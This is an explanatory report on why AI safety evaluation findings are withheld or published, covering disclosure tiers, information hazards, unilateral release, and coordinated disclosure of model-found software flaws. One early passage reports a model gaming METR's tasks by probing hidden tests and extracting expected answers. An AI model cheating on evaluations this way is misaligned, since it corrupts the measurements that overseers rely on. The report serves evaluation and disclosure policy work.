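# Why some AI safety test findings are not published

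## What an AI evaluation produces and who sees it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually run these tests before releasing a model. Third-party evaluators, which are private or government organisations outside the company, run their own tests or review the company's. Much of what the public learns about a new model's dangers comes from its system card, a report the developer publishes with the model that includes safety test results. A system card contains only part of what the testers found. Developers, evaluators and governments withhold the rest because an attacker could use it or because it would reveal classified information or a trade secret, so everyone else has to judge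 the model from the published findings.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests how much frontier models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, which the name suggests had its guardrails removed. OpenAI also let METR see the raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers, and provided a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including this one, though developers give it access and free usage.

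METR gave the model a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests grading its work, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon exceeds 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

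METR considers none of these numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's post does not include those scores, so someone who reads only the post sees the conclusion and three unreliable measurements, but not all of the evidence behind the conclusion.

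METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

### The layers of the record

The full record of an AI evaluation is much larger than a short public post about it. It includes everything the test produced, from the conclusion to the transcripts and the details of the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and its interactions with the test environment, along with the model version, the code and all the settings. If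 a second model marks the answers, evaluators should keep its logs as well.

Elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, adds much more material. Testers work by trial and error, trying a prompt, reading the failures, and changing something before they try again. The Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and saving a separate 20–30% for the final score, so that the score isn't inflated by prompts fitted to those questions. It also asks testers to record every setting they tried, which ones they dropped and why, and any methods they used to get past the model's safeguards. This is sound science, but it leaves a careful evaluator of a dangerous model with tested instructions for bringing out its dangerous capabilities.

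Whether to publish or withhold is therefore a separate decision for each layer of the record. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, issued in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, offers defaults for biology tests. It has three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted networks (such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers), and a private one for those directly responsible for guarding against the risk. The table lists eight layers, ordered roughly from least to most revealing, alongside those defaults.

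| Layer | What it holds | Forum's default for biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The question, the field, the model tested | Public |
| Conclusion | Overall risk level, or whether the model crossed a threshold | Public |
| Scores | Success rates, human comparisons, uncertainty | Public in full for public benchmarks, in summary for private ones |
| Method | Design of the test, marking, analysis | Outline public, depth for trusted networks |
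| Test questions | The tasks and their correct answers | Harmless examples public, private question sets private |
| Elicitation recipe | Prompts, tools and extra training | Outline for trusted networks, detail there or private |
| Full transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did | No tier of their own; specific vulnerabilities private |
| Details of the model | Training data, architecture, workings of the safeguards | Training data private; other details not covered |

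Publications differ in how much detail they give. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens with little more than the conclusion that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. That conclusion is alarming, but it gives an attacker no information about where any flaw is.

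In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI gave the computing budget and explained that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It did not include transcripts of the attacks. Published scores also go out of date quickly. UK AISI later found that a newer version of the same model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that the April version had failed.

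Withholding one layer also weakens the layers above it. A score is hard to interpret without the method. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, that developers' reports frequently omit basic facts about method. One of their examples is ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change probably improved the test, but outsiders cannot interpret the new score or compare it with older ones unless OpenAI documents what it did.

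The table's ordering is only a rough guide, because sensitivity depends on the result as well as the layer. The Frontier Model Forum would normally publish high-level findings, but not one that confirms a specific new biological threat. It would normally name the model, but not if the test exposed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Some of the experts it consulted also want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. This is reasonable, since a negative result may only show that the testers did not try hard enough, and outsiders need the details to judge whether they did. A drawback of this approach overall is that readers would see the fullest reports on the models that worry testers least, and could start to treat a thin report as bad news.

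### Who receives a finding, and what for

The developer needs the most detail, because it has to fix the model and decide whether to release it. An engineer needs the transcript showing how users got around the filter, since a report that says only that some users can do so is of little help.

Third-party evaluators want the developer's results to compare with their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these evaluators confirm a developer's tests, study the same question with different methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. Confirming tests requires the most documentation. To re-run a test on a model that fell just short of a danger threshold, an evaluator needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking scheme.

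Governments use findings to anticipate and prepare for threats. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI urged organisations to keep up with security updates, access controls and logging. That advice required only the conclusion and the scores. Still, government testers can get unusually deep access. In one exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI tested with the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure what the models could do without them. Governments may also know things about weapons that no developer knows.

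Other developers are a less obvious audience. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and a good test is useful to anyone with a similar model. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement, which it described as the first of its kind. Vetted researchers can look for mistakes in the method and try to repeat the result. They generally need the method, some of the questions and enough detail about how the testers drew out the model's abilities to know whether they pushed it hard.

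The last audience is the public, which includes customers, journalists, legislators and unvetted scientists. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published evidence helps governments and other outsiders avoid both too much caution and too little, and gives society time to prepare for future capabilities. The upper layers are enough for most of these purposes, provided the account of the method is honest. But the public also includes attackers and competitors, who can read anything that is published.

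Publishing test questions can also make a test unreliable. Anything on the open internet may end up in the training data of later models, and a model's score on questions it has already seen is not a good measure of its abilities. ISED thinks evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of their questions, even harmless ones.

### The grounds for holding back

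Most other decisions to withhold a finding are made for one of four reasons. The finding may describe a vulnerability, in software or in a model's own safeguards, that someone could exploit before its owner fixes it. It may describe a misuse pathway, the steps by which a model could help someone work towards a biological or chemical weapon. It may draw on classified information, which testers have no right to release. Or it may contain proprietary details, such as how a company trains its models, that a competitor could copy. Vulnerabilities and misuse pathways are information hazards, risks that arise from the spread of true information, while releasing a trade secret may harm only its owner.

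At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies and governments accepted both danger and commercial sensitivity as reasons to withhold information. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to the voluntary promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. In the copy kept by AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, the signatories promise public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information". The text then limits the exception to harm that is out of proportion to the benefit to society, but the wording leaves it unclear whether that limit applies to both grounds or only the commercial one.

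Under the same paragraph, companies that keep a finding from the public should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The paragraph doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate or whether the balance is right, so in practice the company holding the information makes the first judgement.

### How much an outside evaluator gets to see

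"Sharing with trusted actors" can mean anything from a one-line assurance to a large set of documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the phrase more specific by defining three levels of disclosure for four types of information. The levels apply to what a developer tells an outside evaluator, not to public disclosure.

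| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; hazardous topics included | Share of potentially hazardous data, and how much got past the filters | Full composition, selection methods, supervised queries of the data |
| Deployment settings | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Sampling settings; non-public tool and data configurations | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
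| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the results, including conflicting ones | Method, sample size, confidence intervals | Full reports, transcripts of attacks on the model, tests of safeguards |
| Safety measures | List of safeguards, incident types and known vulnerabilities | Design, thresholds and performance of filters | Direct access to the filters and the data used to train refusals |

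With minimal disclosure, an evaluator has to take the developer's word. METR was once in roughly that position, when OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. With substantial disclosure, the evaluator can judge whether the developer's test was sound. Only comprehensive disclosure lets the evaluator read the transcripts and discover, for example, that a reassuring score came from a badly run test. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked transcripts could do harm because they might contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. Their remedies include cutting passages not central to the result, restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements.

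A developer can choose a different level for each type of information. It can also weigh information against access to the model itself, and offer more of one in place of the other. A developer nervous about handing over documents might instead let evaluators retrain the model on data they choose, which often reveals hidden abilities. Documents can't fully replace access, because some flaws are very hard to find by questioning a model from outside, even with extensive documentation. Evaluators also need enough time, since few people can make use of full transcripts in a week. A European code of practice for AI developers treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

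Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer detailed descriptions of their internal tests and deeper access to the model without significant security risk. They found no frontier company that appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level on training data. But they worked from public documents, so private arrangements may be more generous than their survey suggests.

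## When publishing a finding increases danger

A true finding can help someone do harm in several ways, which Bostrom (2011) sorted into types in *Information Hazards*. His examples range from bomb designs to spoiled film endings, but four of his types fit the record of an AI evaluation well.

A data hazard is a specific piece of data that creates risk if it spreads, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an evaluation record, it might be a working attack program or the exact prompt that gets past a model's filters. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk if it spreads, even without such detail. A well-prepared person may need only the idea, and sometimes people attempt something because they learn it is possible. For instance, an attacker can infer from OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, even without the details behind it, that using a model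 to search for flaws is worth the effort.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for a good one, so anything that narrows the search helps them. Bostrom observed that defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as the defenders focus better on their own worst weaknesses. Scores broken down by type of attack can narrow the search because they show which tasks a model helps with most. McCaslin and colleagues accept attention hazards as a reason to leave details out of a public report.

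A template hazard arises when people have an example to imitate, as when one firm copies another's way of working or a person picks up bad habits from a role model. In testing, the template is the procedure: how the testers split a task into steps, which tools they gave the model, and when they made it start again. A reader could copy this procedure from a full transcript even if an editor had cut every dangerous fact.

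Redaction, the removal of passages before a wider audience sees a document, works much better on some hazards than on others. An editor can cut a line of code from a report, but can't easily cut an idea that is the report's conclusion. A visible cut can also attract attention. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden material is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

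Bostrom listed these harms without weighing them against the benefits of information. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) attempted part of that weighing for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI held back its larger versions in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the danger. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the security arguments work for software flaws because of particular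 facts about software that may not hold for AI.

Publication helps attackers only to the extent that it adds to what they already have. Someone who knows a trick, or would soon discover it, gains little from reading about it, and someone who can't apply it gains nothing. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on the kind of information. A scientific insight helps strong groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, while finished code can help people with very little skill. Similarly, a test procedure that works as written is useful to many more people than an explanation of why it works.

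Publication helps defenders if it leads to a fix, which requires that a fix exists, that people work on it, and that it spreads. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only completely effective remedy he could offer was to abandon master keys. Publishing such findings was normal in his field, computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

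Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often harder to defend against than software flaws, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software fix can stop people recognising each other by voice. Detection is also limited. The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator, found that after a detector had screened out some of its articles, the rest were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases. However, they considered only the effects on security and not the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not by itself justify secrecy.

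One evaluation of a company's model can easily reveal both weaknesses that the company can fix and weaknesses that it may not be able to fix. If the weakness is in a filter that runs on the company's own computers, the company can repair it for all users at once, which favours disclosure after the repair. If the model itself gives dangerous help and people have already downloaded it, the company may have no way to repair it, which weakens the case for disclosure.

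### A rule for each layer

The comparison suggests a simple rule for each layer of the record. A tester should publish a layer if:

added benefit > added chance of successful misuse × harm from that misuse

Publishing a finding increases the chance of a successful attack only if the attacker would have failed without it. The benefit of publishing includes any harm that defenders prevent because they read the finding.

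As an invented example, suppose successful misuse would do 10,000 units of harm. Publishing the headline score brings 5 units of benefit and adds a 0.001% chance of misuse, which is 0.1 units of expected harm, so the tester publishes it. Publishing the full protocol as well would raise the total benefit to 8 units and the total added chance of misuse to 0.1%, which is 10 units of expected harm. The protocol would therefore add 3 units of benefit and 9.9 units of expected harm, so the tester withholds it.

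The rule also counts against revealing too little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an option in which evaluators disclose that a review took place, along with its purpose and dates, but none of the findings. This offers some assurance, but outsiders can't tell what the evaluators found or whether the developer dealt with it. In the invented example, choosing this option would prevent at most 0.1 units of expected harm and lose most of the 5 units of benefit.

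Every input is a guess, however, and some layers are far more sensitive to these guesses than others. The decision to publish the score would change only if the true chance of misuse were 50 times the estimate, but the decision about the protocol reverses if the true chance is 0.03% instead of 0.1%. No experiment can distinguish between those two rates for an event that has never happened, so two careful testers could reach opposite decisions about the protocol and neither could prove the other wrong.

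Uncertainty about the chance of harm can also raise the expected harm. Suppose the tester thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is just over 0.5%, almost all of it from the 1% case, so the expected harm is about 50, five times the original figure. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues on similar grounds that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution.

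But the tester should also count small probabilities of benefit. If the protocol also gave defenders an extra 0.1% chance of preventing the same disaster, that alone would be worth 10 units and the tester should publish. Testers can easily overlook this if they imagine unlikely attacks in detail but enter a modest round number for the value of openness, which largely decides the result against publishing before they do the calculation.

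Judging layers one at a time can also miss how they combine. A dangerous project may need several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues point out that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to release. An outline of a method may be harmless until another laboratory publishes its prompts. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, instead of considering only their own paper. That question doesn't always favour secrecy. Bostrom described a "norm hazard", in which convenient exceptions weaken the habit of truthful reporting, and assessing a single finding in isolation overlooks that harm.

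### When several people hold the same finding

A developer, its outside evaluators and a government institute may all hold the same finding and disagree about whether to release it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes harmful releases too likely, even if everyone means well. Each holder estimates the value of release, and some estimates are too high. One release is enough to make the finding public, so the outcome depends on the holder with the highest estimate.

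If each of N holders of a finding has an independent chance p of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that it gets out is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five holders and a 10% chance each, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the finding gets out 41% of the time. With ten holders, it gets out 65% of the time. Holders who rely on the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes, so their chances are not independent and the figure falls towards 10%.

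Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was shielding policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing it was wrong.

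They proposed several remedies. Holders can pool their reasoning, although this may spread the information they are worried about. Each holder can set a higher bar for acting alone, and raise it as the number of holders grows. Holders can also vote. If the five in the example followed the majority, they would wrongly release the finding less than 1% of the time.

The curse is as much a reason to worry about vetoes as about leaks, because the same arithmetic applies when any one holder can block publication. If five parties must all approve a report and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a report that should be published stays secret 41% of the time. Formal publication of AI test results often looks more like this case. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI alone could have blocked it.

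Bostrom and colleagues also conceded that history may favour people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. Non-disclosure agreements put similar pressure on AI evaluators today, which weakens the case for asking them to be even more deferential.

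### Rediscovery, mistakes and warnings

Withholding a finding achieves little if attackers soon discover it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this likely for software flaws, which are easier to find than new scientific results, but they gave no measured rate of rediscovery. They also warned against judging the chance of rediscovery by the most capable attackers. A state may be able to repeat a laboratory's work when many smaller groups cannot. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that sharing an easily rediscovered hazard is safer when the likely attackers are few and skilled than when they are numerous and unskilled. This distinction is less clear when an unskilled person has access to a powerful AI model, since they might rediscover the hazard by asking it.

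Secrecy can also preserve mistakes. Biologists once withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin that they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise, but other laboratories contradicted the claim after receiving samples. AI testers can raise false alarms too. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time and information are better able to detect when a test overstates a model's dangerous abilities. If outsiders cannot examine an alarming result, a developer may needlessly restrict a useful model, or a government may prepare for the wrong threat.

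Defenders can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) say that rivals have a shared interest in exchanging warnings, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The document grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It suggests that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may want to inform others so that they can reduce the risk. But it adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share".

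That distinction is hard to apply, because a good test of a dangerous capability includes a serious attempt to elicit it. Readers lose least from a withheld method when the model succeeds at a dangerous task, since the success is evidence of the capability even if the testers keep their prompts private. Readers most need to see the methods that failed, which are usually less useful to an attacker, although they might work on a later model.

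## Vulnerabilities in software and in a model's own safeguards

Many tests of hacking ability use practice targets, such as UK AISI's simulated networks, and breaking into one of those puts nobody at risk. But developers also test models on real software. If a model finds a zero-day, which is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about or haven't had time to fix, an attacker could use it against anyone who runs that software.

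Researchers have a good scientific reason to test models on undiscovered flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model had become too capable for most of the company's existing benchmarks. Tests built from known flaws can also measure memory instead of skill. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to attack known flaws in Linux, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. An undiscovered flaw can't be in the training data, so a model that finds one has shown real skill.

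In these tests, the model received a short instruction to find a vulnerability in a copy of a program that was cut off from the internet. A successful run produced a bug report, steps to reproduce the problem and a demonstration attack. Publishing the transcript would give readers the attack, and disclosing even the program's name would show them where to look.

A flaw is more dangerous if the model that finds it can also turn it into a complete attack. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although in a test setup without some of the browser's usual defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for not making Mythos Preview generally available.

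### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Security researchers had to decide how to handle vulnerabilities long before AI models could find them. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

The private report goes to the company that sells the software or, for open-source software, to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a person generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and the report includes a suggested fix if Anthropic has one. If the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

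Those who report a software flaw customarily give its maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, and Anthropic applies this deadline to everything it reports before 2027. For later reports, it has set targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainers are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days.

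The maintainers then release a fix, but it protects only the people who install it, so Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. Some projects wait much longer. Crypto Valley Journal's *Bitcoin Core security flaws* (2026) describes three flaws that the developers of Bitcoin's main software fixed in releases from October 2025. The developers didn't describe the flaws publicly until November 2026, two weeks after they stopped supporting the last vulnerable line of versions.

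This delay protects users less than it once did. The fix to an open-source program is public, and a skilled person can study it to work out what was wrong. According to Carlini and colleagues, such a person used to need days or weeks to turn a fix into a working attack. Mythos Preview did it without help, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. Many users take far longer to install a fix. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems. Those systems would still be vulnerable when the 30-day wait ended, and an attacker with a capable model might not need the published details.

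### Arguments over deadlines

Without a publication deadline, a company can leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. Its customers can't switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks because they don't know about the flaw, and an attacker may have found it independently. A deadline gives the company a reason to act, provided the finder has a record of publishing when deadlines pass.

A finder who publishes an unfixed flaw on schedule also informs attackers. Google and Microsoft clashed over this in 2015, according to Tech Brew, after Google disclosed a vulnerability under its rigid 90-day policy. OpenAI avoids the problem by not promising dates. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually lets the company publish only with the consent of whoever is responsible for the software. OpenAI may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the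 recipient has not acted diligently. However, OpenAI decides what counts as diligence, and outsiders have no date after which they can ask why they have heard nothing.

Disclosure deadlines work best on a company that has enough staff to fix a flaw but prioritizes other work. They do much less to speed up volunteers who are already fixing flaws as fast as they can, and a great many reports from AI testing go to volunteers.

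### The Mythos Preview findings

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so Anthropic withheld the details of almost all of them.

Carlini and colleagues described a few of the fixed flaws in full. One was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. They described some unfixed flaws only in general terms, without naming the software. They also supported the headline number with a sample of 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating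 in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders before attackers could get anything similar. This is managed access, in which only vetted people receive sensitive material, under set conditions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. By October, security professionals outside the original group could apply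 for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's count is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own estimates because the people responsible for the software judged the flaws worth fixing.

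Progress on open-source software has been slower. The table uses the May report and that month's figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, as preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists. The November figures come from the dashboard as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
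|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the reported flaws by May and about 12% by November. Many candidates have had no human review, and 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94% to be real flaws, including duplicates of known problems and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

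### What critics dispute

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, found it strange that maintainers had fixed so few of them, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Mozilla's numbers are only partial evidence against his first point, because they compare two Anthropic models with each other, not with a rival's. His objection about trust is harder to answer. Anthropic had a good reason to hide the unfixed flaws, but hiding them prevented anyone else from checking most of its claim.

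As more results became public, outsiders could check some of them. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, examined Anthropic's public list of findings about five months after the launch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

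Estimates of severity have fallen as the judges have become more independent of Anthropic. The contractors in April mostly agreed with the model. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. The maintainers' figure is lower still. The three groups judged different samples, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the decline is a reason to discount a severity rating that comes only from the model. Garrity also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. Of Mythos Preview's five findings about curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

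Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but its detailed list showed 202. Part of the gap could be because Anthropic reveals details only after the flaw's disclosure window closes. Anthropic later found that many reported flaws were duplicates, so the number of reported flaws fell between October and November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

### Proving possession without publishing

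In April, Anthropic partly addressed the problem of trust by publishing cryptographic commitments. A commitment lets someone keep a document private today and prove later that they already had it. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two different files that give the same string.

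The finder writes a report, *m*, and picks a long random value, *r*. The finder then joins the two, hashes the result and publishes only the hash:

c = H(r ‖ m)

After the maintainers fix the flaw, the finder publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with *c*. If the finder has changed even one character of the report, the hashes won't match.

The random value stops people from guessing a report's contents. Suppose a report contained only the name of a program and the type of flaw. With 5,000 likely programs and 20 types, an attacker could hash all 100,000 combinations almost instantly and find the match. A long random value makes the number of combinations too large to search. Anthropic's description of its hashed documents doesn't list a random value, but the documents include a full description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. An attacker would have to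 guess that text exactly, so the omission probably matters little.

A matching hash proves that the finder had the document when the hash appeared. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or severe, or that a model found it without help. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hash alone can't rule out an empty file. The "date committed" on Anthropic's list comes from the company's records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash, so a sceptic should count from the first day that somebody outside the company saved a copy of the hash.

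A dishonest finder could also commit to a thousand guesses and later reveal only the ones that were right. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from its list, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and by marking the ones it withdraws. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than the 202 listed as fixed. Withdrawal can be innocent, since editing a report gives it a new hash and a new entry. But an entry withdrawn before its details are public shows only its hash and date, so outsiders can't tell a corrected report from a false alarm.

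### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Commitments do not get flaws fixed, and fixing them is now the slowest part of the process for open-source software. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 flaws on the same day, with a 90-day deadline before publication, and the maintainers can fix 20 a week between them. They will have fixed about 260 by the deadline. If the developer then publishes everything, attackers will learn of about 740 flaws they can still exploit. The maintainers would have to fix about 78 a week to finish in time. With a 30-day deadline, more than 900 flaws would still be open.

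The developer could instead send 20 reports a week, so that the maintainers fix each flaw soon after they hear of it. No deadline would expire, but some maintainers would wait nearly a year to learn about a flaw the developer already knew of, and an attacker might find it in the meantime. If attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding any given flaw, they would find about seven a month when 740 are open.

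Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable rate with a project before sending it many findings, and by May some maintainers had asked it to slow down. This is considerate, but it means the 90-day clock hasn't started for most of the backlog. Delay already has a visible downside, because Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Some of those fixes may have been accidental. Still, they suggest that other people can find the same flaws, and an attacker who found one could exploit it.

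The invented rate of 20 fixes a week is close to the real one. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of fixed flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 532, or about 23 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remained. The true time may be shorter, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement and some reports will be false alarms. But no plausible correction would bring it near 90 days.

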